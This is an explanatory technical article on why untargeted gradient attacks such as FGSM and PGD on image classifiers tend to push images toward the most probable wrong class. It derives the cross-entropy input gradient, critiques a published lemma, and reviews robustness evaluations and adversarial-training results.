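# Why untargeted gradient attacks steer toward the most probable wrong class, and when that direction becomes uninformative

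## Untargeted attacks, softmax and cross-entropy

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, although the image looks the same to a person. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific one chosen by the attacker. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, gives an example of each. The untargeted attack tries to get an airplane classified as anything else, and the targeted attack tries to get a ship classified as a dog.

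Researchers rely heavily on untargeted attacks, both to test classifiers and to train more resistant ones. Most of these attacks follow the gradient of a loss function called cross-entropy. Although any wrong answer counts as a success, the wrong answers mostly aren't scattered across classes. An image of a dog, for example, tends to be misclassified as a cat. The explanation starts with how a classifier turns an image into a set of probabilities.

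### From image to probabilities

A standard classifier has two parts, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, set out. The feature extractor comprises every layer except the last, and turns the pixels of an image x into a list of numbers f(x), the features. The last layer is linear. For each class k it holds a weight vector w_k, multiplies this with the features and adds a constant, the bias b_k:

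z_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k

The result z_k is the logit of class k, a raw score that can take any value. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, call w_k the prototype of class k because the product w_k · f(x) measures how closely the features resemble that class. The name is slightly inexact, since the product also grows with the length of w_k, and a class with a long weight vector can score well without any closer resemblance. This matters less in practice because the lengths were nearly equal across classes when Hou, Han and Li (2022) examined them in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*.

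The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The sum runs over all classes, including k itself. The temperature τ is 1 in ordinary classifiers. Raising τ flattens the probabilities, which all approach the same value as τ grows without limit. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the class with the highest logit approaches 1. The ranking of the classes stays the same at any temperature.

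Suppose a toy classifier has three classes, two features and no biases. A photograph of a dog has the features (2, 1), and the prototypes are (1.5, 1) for dog, (1, 0) for cat and (−0.5, 1) for truck. The dog logit is 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4. The cat and truck logits, computed the same way, are 2 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | at τ = 2 | at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (true class) | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.402 |
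| Cat | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.329 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

At τ = 1, cat is more than seven times as probable as truck. At τ = 10, the two are almost equally probable, although the image, features and logits are unchanged.

Cross-entropy scores these probabilities against the correct label y. For a single image with one correct label it comes down to

L(x, y) = −log p_y

where the logarithm is the natural one. For the dog above, at τ = 1, the loss is −log 0.867 = 0.143. Had the classifier given dog a probability of only 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to push this number down, and an attacker adjusts the image to push it up.

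### The limit ε and the input gradient

An adversarial perturbation δ is the change that an attacker adds to an image x, so the classifier receives x + δ. The change has to be limited, because otherwise the attacker could simply paste in a picture of a truck. The usual limit, ε, is the most that any pixel value can change. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. An ε of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. This is the common setting on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

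*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how very small changes to pixels can greatly change a network's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the score rises by about 96m. Deep networks are not weighted sums of pixels, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The success of the attack it builds on that assumption is evidence for the argument.

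That attack needs to know which way to move each pixel value, and the input gradient supplies this. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The computation requires full access to the model. The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step:

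x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the limit could raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.007, roughly the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record after the network's rescaling, to make the network classify an image of a panda as a gibbon.

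The targeted version, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives beside the untargeted one, replaces the true class with the chosen class c and reverses the sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, c))

A targeted step lowers the loss for the target class c, which raises the probability of c. The untargeted step only moves away from the true class y, without specifying a target class.

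A loss that curves can defeat a single large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and computes the gradient afresh each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. Implementations also keep each value between 0 and 1 so the result remains a valid image. The word "descent" in the method's name is slightly inaccurate, since an untargeted attack increases the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool. Attackers often run it from several random starting points within the limit.

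PGD usually needs only a few steps to fool a classifier with no defence. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, with ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4. The median image took three steps to be misclassified, by which point no pixel value can have changed by more than three quarters of ε.

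### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The defence that has held up best is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation nested inside another, with θ standing for the classifier's weights:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way with their one-step method on the MNIST handwritten digits, cutting the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximisation. Their best CIFAR-10 model of 2017 was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks.

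A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy should be the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and *RobustBench* (2020), the benchmark that ranks published defences, defines it this way. Nobody can check every perturbation for a large network, so the robust accuracy researchers report is the share of test images still classified correctly under a given attack.

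Robust accuracy has improved considerably since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at ε = 8/255, where an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so the attack causes it to misclassify nearly one image in five that it would otherwise get right. Its clean accuracy is also about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier.

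### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists. As Zimmermann and colleagues point out, a failed attack can mean either that the classifier is robust on that image or that the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and it will be too high if the attack is weak.

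Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the bound was tight. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used a more careful attack and lowered the model's accuracy by about two points, to 44.03%.

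On other networks, PGD misses adversarial examples. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used networks small enough for an exact search, which either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. On one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.4, PGD produced an error rate of 39.22%, but the true rate was 48.98%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for almost ten images in every hundred. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks. Nearly every model was less robust than its paper had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

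Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the attacks used to evaluate defenses were strong enough. They replaced a defended model's last layer with a new one, built so that an adversarial example was certain to exist within the perturbation limit, and reran the attack from the original paper. The attack was too weak to pass this test in eleven of thirteen published evaluations.

Doldo and colleagues observed that PGD with a fixed step often falls into a cycle, returning to the same few points on the edge of the allowed region, so further steps change nothing. Gowal and colleagues constructed a simpler failure with a single input value and three classes. Moving the input to the left lets one wrong class overtake the true class before the limit. Moving it to the right raises the other wrong class, which never overtakes the true class. An attack that increases the margin loss, meaning the highest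 wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, can therefore fail. If it starts on the right, it moves to the right-hand limit and stops there with the input still correctly classified. Two random starts find the adversarial example only 75% of the time. The gradient is accurate at every point, but from the right it leads towards a class that the attack cannot reach.

### Predictable wrong answers

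The wrong class an attack moves toward can thus decide whether it succeeds, but cross-entropy appears not to favour any wrong class, because its value depends only on p_y. *Complement Objective Training* (2019) traces this to the label, which has a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, so the zeros remove every wrong-class probability from the loss. In the toy example the loss was 0.143, with cat at 0.117 and truck at 0.016. It would still be 0.143 if those two probabilities were swapped or both set to 0.067. The maximum doesn't favour a particular wrong class either, since full confidence in any of them maximises the loss.

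When Hou and colleagues ran a 20-step untargeted PGD attack on a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier, it labeled more than 40% of dog images as cats. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would have put 11% there. The skew is at odds with their natural inference that, in theory, the outcome of an untargeted attack should be unpredictable.

Adversarially trained models show the same pattern. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) averages the errors of 17 CIFAR-10 models under attack and finds that a few pairs of classes account for most of them. Some of these pairs look alike, such as cat and dog or car and truck, while others, such as plane and ship, mainly share a background. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) finds that attacks can make a model mistake one of the six animal classes for another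 more easily than for a vehicle.

On ImageNet, a misclassified image can land in any of 999 wrong classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, found that 71% of their adversarial examples landed among the five classes ranked highest for the original image, only four of which are wrong. Of the images of dogs or other canines, 84.6% were classified as a different canine. This evidence is less direct, because Ozbulak and colleagues crafted each image against one model and recorded the prediction of another, and they allowed a large ε of 38/255. It still suggests that the pattern isn't limited to one network or to ten-class problems.

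The loss is the same however probability is divided among the wrong classes, yet attacks that increase it still favour a few of them. This is because attacks use the gradient of the loss rather than its value, and the gradient contains a separate term for each wrong class.

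## Deriving the input gradient and reading its parts

Although p_y is the only probability in the loss, it depends on every logit. An attacker can lower p_y either by lowering the true-class logit or by raising any of the others, but some of these changes increase the loss much more than others. In the toy example, raising the cat logit from 2 to 2.1 adds 0.0123 to the loss, while raising the truck logit from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.0017. The gradient consists of rates like these, so it can give cat more weight than truck.

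### From the loss to a weighted mixture

Substituting the softmax formula, at τ = 1, into −log p_y splits the loss into two terms:

L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The next step is to differentiate with respect to one logit at a time. The first term contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the wrong classes. The second term contributes exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) for every class, which is just p_k. Together they give

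∂L/∂z_y = −(1 − p_y)

∂L/∂z_k = p_k for each wrong class k

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives this textbook result as the softmax output minus the label. In the toy example, the derivatives are −0.133 for dog, 0.117 for cat and 0.016 for truck.

These numbers sum to zero for any classifier and any image. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits must cancel.

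The pixels affect the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the input gradient of its logit and adds up the results. Writing ∇ for the input gradient,

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇z_k

Croce and Hein give the gradient in this form. It has one negative term for the true class and a positive term for each wrong class. Since the wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, the true-class term can be cut into one piece per wrong class, each of size p_k, and paired off:

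∇L = Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇(z_k − z_y)

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, reach the same sum for an image that the classifier still gets right. One more step separates how large the wrong-class probabilities are in total from how they compare with each other. Let q_k = p_k / (1 − p_y), so that the q_k sum to one. These are the wrong-class shares. Then

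∇L = (1 − p_y) Σ_{k≠y} q_k ∇(z_k − z_y)

Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, derive this factorisation for the gradient with respect to a network's weights. The algebra is the same up to the chain rule, so the factorisation also holds for the gradient with respect to the input pixels. The only assumption about the network's architecture is that its logits have gradients.

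With a linear last layer the formula becomes more specific. Let J be the Jacobian of the features, a table with a row for each feature and a column for each pixel value, whose entries give the rate at which that feature rises as that pixel value rises. Since z_k = w_k · f(x) + b_k, the input gradient of z_k is Jᵀw_k. The bias is a constant and disappears, though it still affects the probabilities. The result is

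∇L = (1 − p_y) Jᵀ Σ_{k≠y} q_k (w_k − w_y)

All classes share the same J because they use one feature extractor. The sum to the right of Jᵀ is a direction in feature space. Because the shares q_k sum to one, this direction equals Σ q_k w_k − w_y, the weighted average of the wrong-class prototypes minus the true-class prototype.

### Overall size, shares and pairwise directions

The factor 1 − p_y multiplies every pixel's gradient value equally, so it changes the size of the gradient but not the signs of its values. It is 0.1 when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and 0.0001 when that probability is 0.9999. PGD with a sign step moves the image the same way in both cases, provided the computer can still represent the gradient.

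The shares q_k say how much of the mixture each wrong class contributes. For any two wrong classes j and k,

q_j / q_k = exp(z_j − z_k)

If one wrong class's logit is one higher than another's, its share is 2.7 times as large, and a lead of three makes it 20 times as large. Because of this exponential growth, the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest probability, often dominates. The ratio between shares doesn't depend on the true-class logit, so a classifier can be extremely confident in the right answer whether its shares are very uneven or perfectly even, and you can't tell which from p_y.

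The remaining part, ∇(z_k − z_y), is the pairwise direction of class k. Moving the input along it raises the logit of k relative to that of the true class faster than moving in any other direction. For a linear last layer it is Jᵀ(w_k − w_y), so it depends on the difference between the two class prototypes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds the same dependence in a synthetic setting. There, the best perturbation for raising one class against another increases the input coordinates that align with the prototype difference and decreases those that oppose it. The paper also shows that rotating the features and prototypes together leaves this perturbation unchanged. Two networks with different weights can therefore share the same attack directions if their features and prototypes have the same lengths and the same angles between them.

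A wrong class's contribution to the gradient depends on the length of its pairwise direction as well as its share of the mixture. In the toy example, cat has 88% of the mixture and truck has 12%. The difference between the cat and dog prototypes is (−0.5, −1), and the difference between truck and dog is (−2, 0), which is nearly twice as long. The weighted sum is (−0.68, −0.88). Moving the features by a tenth of that vector raises cat's logit by 0.12 and truck's by 0.14 relative to dog's, so truck gains slightly faster. Cat would still overtake dog first on a straight path, because it trails by two logits and truck trails by four. The most probable wrong class has the largest weight in the gradient and usually a head start, but it may not gain the fastest.

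### A three-class example

The effect of the shares is easier to see in a more symmetrical classifier with no biases. The true class has the prototype (0, 1), and two wrong classes, A and B, have the prototypes (−0.866, −0.5) and (0.866, −0.5). All three prototypes have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. The pairwise differences are (−0.866, −1.5) for A and (0.866, −1.5) for B, which point 30 degrees to either side of straight down.

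Suppose the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.90 to the true class, 0.08 to A and 0.02 to B. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the feature direction is

0.8 × (−0.866, −1.5) + 0.2 × (0.866, −1.5) = (−0.52, −1.5)

The downward parts add up in full, while the sideways parts partly cancel. The table below compares this image with two others. Its last column shows the feature direction multiplied by 1 − p_y.

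| Features | Probabilities (true, A, B) | Shares (A, B) | Feature direction | Feature gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.80, 2.08) | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.8, 0.2 | (−0.52, −1.5) | (−0.052, −0.15) |
| (0, 1.93) | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5 | (0, −1.5) | (0, −0.15) |
| (−0.80, 6.75) | 0.9999, 0.00008, 0.00002 | 0.8, 0.2 | (−0.52, −1.5) | (−0.000052, −0.00015) |

In the second row the sideways parts cancel completely, so the gradient points straight away from the true prototype and doesn't distinguish A from B. It is nearly as large as in the first row, so the cancellation can't be detected from its size. In the third row the gradient is a thousand times smaller than in the first, but its direction is the same because the features have moved straight up, along the true prototype, which lowers the A and B logits equally and leaves their shares unchanged.

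An even mixture still helps an attacker make progress against the true class, but the gradient doesn't favor either wrong class. If the features moved in a straight line from the first row, the mixed direction would reach the boundary with A after only 2% more distance than the shortest route. From the second row, going straight down would take 15% more distance than heading directly for A or B. The extra distance could matter when the perturbation limit is tight.

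Attackers can change pixels but can't change features directly. A small step along the unsigned input gradient moves the features along J Jᵀ times the feature direction, which can favor one wrong class over another. If J Jᵀ has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the even direction (0, −1.5) moves the features along (−0.75, −1.5), and A gains on the true class almost twice as fast as B. Equal shares therefore rule out a preference in the weights, but the feature extractor can still introduce one.

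### The true-class term does not drop out

Hou and colleagues derived a shorter formula to explain why untargeted attacks behave like targeted ones. Their Lemma 1 concerns a model that labels clean images perfectly. In the notation used above, it states that

∇L = Jᵀ Σ_{k≠y} p_k w_k

The true-class prototype w_y is missing from the final expression because the proof derives the full gradient, including the term −(1 − p_y) w_y, and then sets p_y to 1, which makes that term zero. Xuan and colleagues make the same argument for confident inputs and conclude that an attack begins by approaching the other prototypes rather than by "stepping away" from the true class.

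Setting p_y to 1 also sets every wrong-class probability to zero, so the whole gradient vanishes, including the terms that Lemma 1 keeps. For any p_y below 1, the weights sum to zero, so the dropped term's weight is equal in magnitude to the combined weight of the kept terms. At p_y = 0.9, the true prototype has a weight of −0.1 and the wrong prototypes have a combined weight of 0.1. At p_y = 0.9999, the weights are −0.0001 and 0.0001. Greater confidence shrinks both at the same rate, so the dropped term never becomes negligible relative to the kept terms. Perfect labelling requires only that the true class has the highest logit, not that p_y = 1, which softmax never reaches for finite logits.

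Omitting the true-class prototype can reverse an attack. For the toy photograph of a dog, the wrong-class part of the mixture is 0.88 times the cat prototype plus 0.12 times the truck prototype, or (0.82, 0.12). Moving the features along this vector raises the cat logit by 0.82 per unit, but it raises the dog logit by 1.35, because the dog prototype points in a similar direction and is longer. The classifier becomes more confident that the photograph shows a dog, and the loss falls. Subtracting the dog prototype corrects this by giving a direction that raises the cat logit relative to the dog logit.

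Lemma 1 also fails a more general check. Adding the same vector to every prototype shifts all the logits by the same amount at any given input, so it leaves the classifier's probabilities, and therefore the gradient of the loss, unchanged. The full formula doesn't change either, because it contains only differences between prototypes. The result of Lemma 1 does change, so it can't be the gradient of the loss.

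The shortened formula has a smaller error in the three-class example, where it gives (−0.52, −0.5) instead of (−0.52, −1.5) and is off by 27 degrees. When the shares are equal, its direction is correct but the vector is only a third of the correct length. The missing two thirds come from the true-class term. That proportion grows with the number of classes. If ten prototypes average to zero and the nine wrong classes have equal shares, the true-class term supplies nine tenths of the feature direction. It would therefore be more accurate to describe the gradient in the equal case as pointing away from the true prototype than as pointing towards all the wrong ones, as Xuan and colleagues do.

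Other evidence agrees with the full formula. Xuan and colleagues' own plots show the true-class logit falling under attack in models trained at low temperatures. At very high confidence, standard software can delete only the true-class term, but *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that this is a rounding error.

Much of Hou and colleagues' conclusion still holds when the true-class term is restored. Their formula already weights the wrong classes in the correct proportions, so the most probable wrong class still has the largest weight. They also observe that if only one wrong class had a non-zero probability, the untargeted attack would become a targeted one. This also follows from the full formula, in which the feature direction approaches w_r − w_y as the share of a class r approaches one.

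While the classifier is confident in the true class, a targeted attack on r uses nearly the same direction as the untargeted attack. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) shows that lowering the cross-entropy for a target class t moves the features along Σ p_i (w_t − w_i), summed over all the other classes. When p_y is close to 1, almost all the weight in this sum falls on w_t − w_y. In the first row of the three-class example, a targeted attack on A has the feature gradient (−0.81, −1.35), which is within about 12 degrees of the untargeted gradient. It is ten times as large because a classifier confident in the true class gives the target class almost no probability. Lemma 1 would not show this similarity in direction, because with a single dominant wrong class it would leave only w_r, while the targeted attack also subtracts w_y.

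*Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) misreads the weights in the opposite way. It uses attacks to work out which pixels a classifier relies on, and argues that untargeted attacks might neglect classes other than the original one because those classes have lower probabilities. But the original class has a weight of 1 − p_y in the gradient, not p_y, and the weights of the other classes add up to the same magnitude. An untargeted attack does neglect any individual class with a small share of that total, which is a reasonable argument for adding targeted attacks, as the paper does.

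### The log-odds loss as a smooth maximum

An attacker can remove the shrinking factor 1 − p_y altogether by increasing a different loss, the logarithm of the odds against the true class:

M = log((1 − p_y) / p_y)

The softmax denominator is the same in 1 − p_y and p_y, so it cancels:

M = log Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k − z_y)

Differentiating this expression weights each pairwise direction by exp(z_k − z_y) divided by the whole sum, which is exactly q_k. Hence

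∇M = Σ_{k≠y} q_k ∇(z_k − z_y) = ∇L / (1 − p_y)

The gradient of the log-odds loss M points in the same direction as the gradient of cross-entropy everywhere. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proved in *MMA Training* that the two gradients are proportional, and called M the soft logit margin loss. In exact arithmetic, PGD with a sign step would follow the same path with either loss.

Korbit and Zanon write the cross-entropy loss as L = log(1 + exp(M)). The slope of this curve is 1 − p_y, so the curve is almost flat where the classifier is confident. As p_y rises from 0.9 to 0.9999, M falls from −2.2 to −9.2, while L falls only from 0.105 to 0.0001. A large difference in the logits therefore produces a very small difference in the loss, and the gradient shrinks accordingly.

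The formula for M shows that a cross-entropy attack maximises a smooth version of the margin loss, which is the largest logit difference z_k − z_y over the wrong classes k. M is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of these differences, and the largest term dominates the sum. Ding and colleagues proved that, with K classes, M is never below the margin loss and never more than log(K − 1) above it. The exact gap is −log q_r, where r is the runner-up. In the first row of the three-class example, M is −2.20 and the margin loss is −2.42, a gap of 0.22. The gap shrinks to zero as one wrong class's share approaches 1. It is widest when all the shares are equal, reaching 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

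Because of this gap, an attack can make M positive without fooling the classifier. M turns positive when p_y falls below 0.5, but the image may still be correctly classified if the remaining probability is spread over several classes. With ten classes, the true class can remain the most probable with a probability barely above 0.1. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the distance to the point where M = 0 as a lower bound on the distance to a misclassification. The margin loss, by contrast, turns positive exactly when a wrong class overtakes the true one.

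Regrouping the gradient around the runner-up shows how the two losses differ in direction:

∇M = ∇(z_r − z_y) + Σ_{k≠y} q_k ∇(z_k − z_r)

The first term is the gradient of the margin loss. The sum adds the influence of the remaining wrong classes, each weighted by its share, and the term for r itself is zero. Yu and colleagues use a similar expansion that gives the runner-up's pairwise direction the full weight of 1 − p_y. In the three-class example, the margin loss gives (−0.87, −1.5), and B, with its share of 0.2, adds (0.35, 0), which brings the total back to (−0.52, −1.5).

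The two losses' directions differ most when A and B are nearly tied. If the features move from A's side of the diagram to B's, the feature direction of the margin loss jumps from (−0.87, −1.5) to (0.87, −1.5) when B becomes the runner-up. The cross-entropy direction turns gradually and passes through (0, −1.5). Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the margin loss unstable in practice and attributed this to such jumps, so they trained with the smooth version. In an attack, the same smoothness means that the cross-entropy direction doesn't clearly favor either class while the two are close.

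The temperature τ controls how closely the smooth maximum follows the real one. The ratio of two shares becomes exp((z_j − z_k)/τ), and the gradient of cross-entropy is multiplied by 1/τ. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that as τ approaches zero, the attack direction in logit space becomes a "label-flip" vector, which raises one wrong logit and lowers the true one. In the first row of the three-class example, setting τ = 0.5 changes the shares of A and B from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06, and the feature direction becomes (−0.76, −1.5). At τ = 2, the shares are 0.67 and 0.33, and the direction is (−0.29, −1.5), much closer to straight down.

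## Predicting which wrong class the attack will move toward

Before the attack takes its first step, the shares can help predict which wrong class it will move toward. The lengths of the pairwise directions also matter, so the prediction requires the gradients as well as the probabilities.

### The procedure

The toy photograph of a dog is enough to show the steps, if its two features stand in for pixels.

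1. Run the classifier on the clean image and compute the wrong-class shares, which are 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for truck.
2. Find the runner-up, which is cat. This is already a reasonable first guess.
3. Compute the pairwise direction g_k = ∇(z_k − z_y) for the runner-up and the next few classes, at a cost of one backward pass through the network per class. For cat it is (−0.5, −1) and for truck (−2, 0).
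4. Form the step that PGD would take, s = sign(Σ q_k g_k), and multiply it with each g_k to see how fast each class gains on the true one. Here s = (−1, −1), so cat gains 1.5 logits per unit of movement and truck gains 2. Then divide each class's logit gap by its rate. Cat needs 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 units and truck needs 4 / 2 = 2, so the prediction is cat.
5. Attack many images and compare the predictions with a confusion table, which has a row for each true class and a column for each class predicted after the attack.

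The number from step 4 also estimates the ε the attack needs. The estimate assumes the logits change linearly, so it is most reliable when the boundary is close. The table should record the class at the first misclassification, because continuing the attack raises the loss further and may move the input into another class.

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) gives confusion tables for adversarially trained models on six datasets. The tables are roughly symmetric, so if attacks often turn class A into class B, they often turn B into A as well. In images of house numbers, for example, attacks often turn sixes into eights and eights into sixes. On STL-10, a set of photographs with ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10, attacks almost never turned a dog into a truck.

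Raw counts in such a table can mislead because some classes are much easier to attack than others. On one CIFAR-10 model that Tian and colleagues attacked with PGD, accuracy was 25.3% for cats and 71.6% for automobiles, so the cat row held more than twice as many errors. Dividing each row by its total number of errors makes the rows comparable. The table also gives a baseline forecast, which is the most common wrong class for each true class. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* found that robust models confuse classes mainly in pairs, so guessing "cat" for every dog would often be right. An individual image's shares are only worth computing if they predict the wrong class more accurately than this baseline.

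### Why an early lead grows

The forecast uses the gradient at the clean image, but PGD computes a new gradient at every step. The wrong class that leads early usually stays ahead, and its lead tends to grow. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, a step that raises the leading class's logit by 0.5 more than another wrong class's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1.65. The next step then follows the leading class's direction more closely and raises its logit further.

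In the first row of the three-class example, A has a share of 0.8 and B has 0.2. Repeatedly moving the features by a quarter of the current feature direction raises A's share to 0.83, 0.87 and 0.89 in the first three steps. On the fourth step, A's share reaches 0.92 and A overtakes the true class.

Growth isn't guaranteed, however. With two wrong classes whose pairwise directions are a and b, a small step along the gradient of the log-odds loss changes z_A − z_B at the rate

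q_A |a|² − q_B |b|² − (q_A − q_B) a·b

If a and b are equally long, the rate simplifies to (q_A − q_B)(|a|² − a·b), which is positive whenever A leads and the two directions differ, and zero when A and B are tied. If b is much longer, the rate can be negative. In the toy photograph, the rate for cat against truck is 1.10 − 0.48 − 0.76 = −0.14, so cat's lead shrinks, though not fast enough for truck to reach the boundary first.

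In practice, the most probable wrong class, or runner-up, rarely changes during an attack. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, recorded the runner-up at every step of their attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models. With Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the runner-up changed at least once on only 1.36% of images. These attacks used the margin loss, which ignores every wrong class except the runner-up. Cross-entropy spreads the weight across all the wrong classes, so the runner-up may change more often with that loss when the top wrong classes have similar probabilities.

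### Evidence from attacks that use gradients

If the runner-up dominates the mixture, an untargeted attack should do about as well as a targeted attack on the runner-up. Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, tested both with a single gradient step on CIFAR-10. On one adversarially trained model, accuracy was 55.8% under the untargeted attack and 55.4% under the attack on the runner-up. An attack on the least likely class was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 75.5%. On two other models, the first two attacks differed by at most 2.6 points, and the third left accuracy at least 16 points higher than either. These results match the formula's prediction, but they don't prove that the untargeted and runner-up attacks ended in the same class.

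On ImageNet, wrong classes other than the runner-up are also candidates. In the transfer experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues, 59.6% of the adversarial examples landed in one of the two wrong classes that the second model ranked highest for the clean image, and only another 11.5% landed in the next two. The attacks had aimed at a chosen class on the first model, so the second model's ranking is still a useful predictor of where an image ends up when the attacker was aiming at a different class.

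Hou and colleagues reasoned that if attacks mostly push images toward similar classes, training should concentrate on telling those classes apart. Their defence, self-paced adversarial training (SPAT), fixes the lengths of the features and prototypes, so that a logit depends only on the angle θ_k between the features and the prototype of class k. It multiplies each wrong-class logit by cos θ_k + 0.2, so a wrong class with a cosine of 0.8 keeps its whole logit, while one with a cosine of 0.1 keeps only 30%. Similar classes therefore contribute most to the loss, and training puts the most weight on separating them from the true class. The true-class logit is multiplied by 1 − cos θ_y + 0.2, which is larger when the features are far from the true prototype.

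A second part of the loss penalises changes between the clean image's probabilities p_k and the attacked image's probabilities p′_k. Besides a standard measure of the difference between the two, it includes

Σ_k [ p_k log(p_k / p′_k) ]²

The factor p_k makes the classes that were probable on the clean image count most.

After this training, 20-step PGD caused the model to misclassify 30.6% of dog images as cats, down from more than 40% for the normally trained model. This drop doesn't establish that the pull toward cat weakened. The normally trained model had no adversarial training, so the drop combines the effects of adversarial training and reweighting. The reweighted model also makes far fewer errors under attack. It classifies 58.33% of attacked images correctly, and if its accuracy on dogs were the same, nearly three quarters of its errors on dogs would be misclassifications as cat.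 Dogs are usually harder than average, so the real proportion is probably lower, but the errors may well be more concentrated on cat than before.

The gain in robustness depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. The table gives Hou and colleagues' measurements of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 network at ε = 8/255. TRADES and MART are two earlier variants of adversarial training.

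| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Margin-loss attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.70% | 48.62% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 82.12% | 51.82% | 49.96% | 47.32% |
| MART | 83.08% | 54.87% | 51.23% | 47.87% |
| SPAT | 84.08% | 58.33% | 50.60% | 48.09% |
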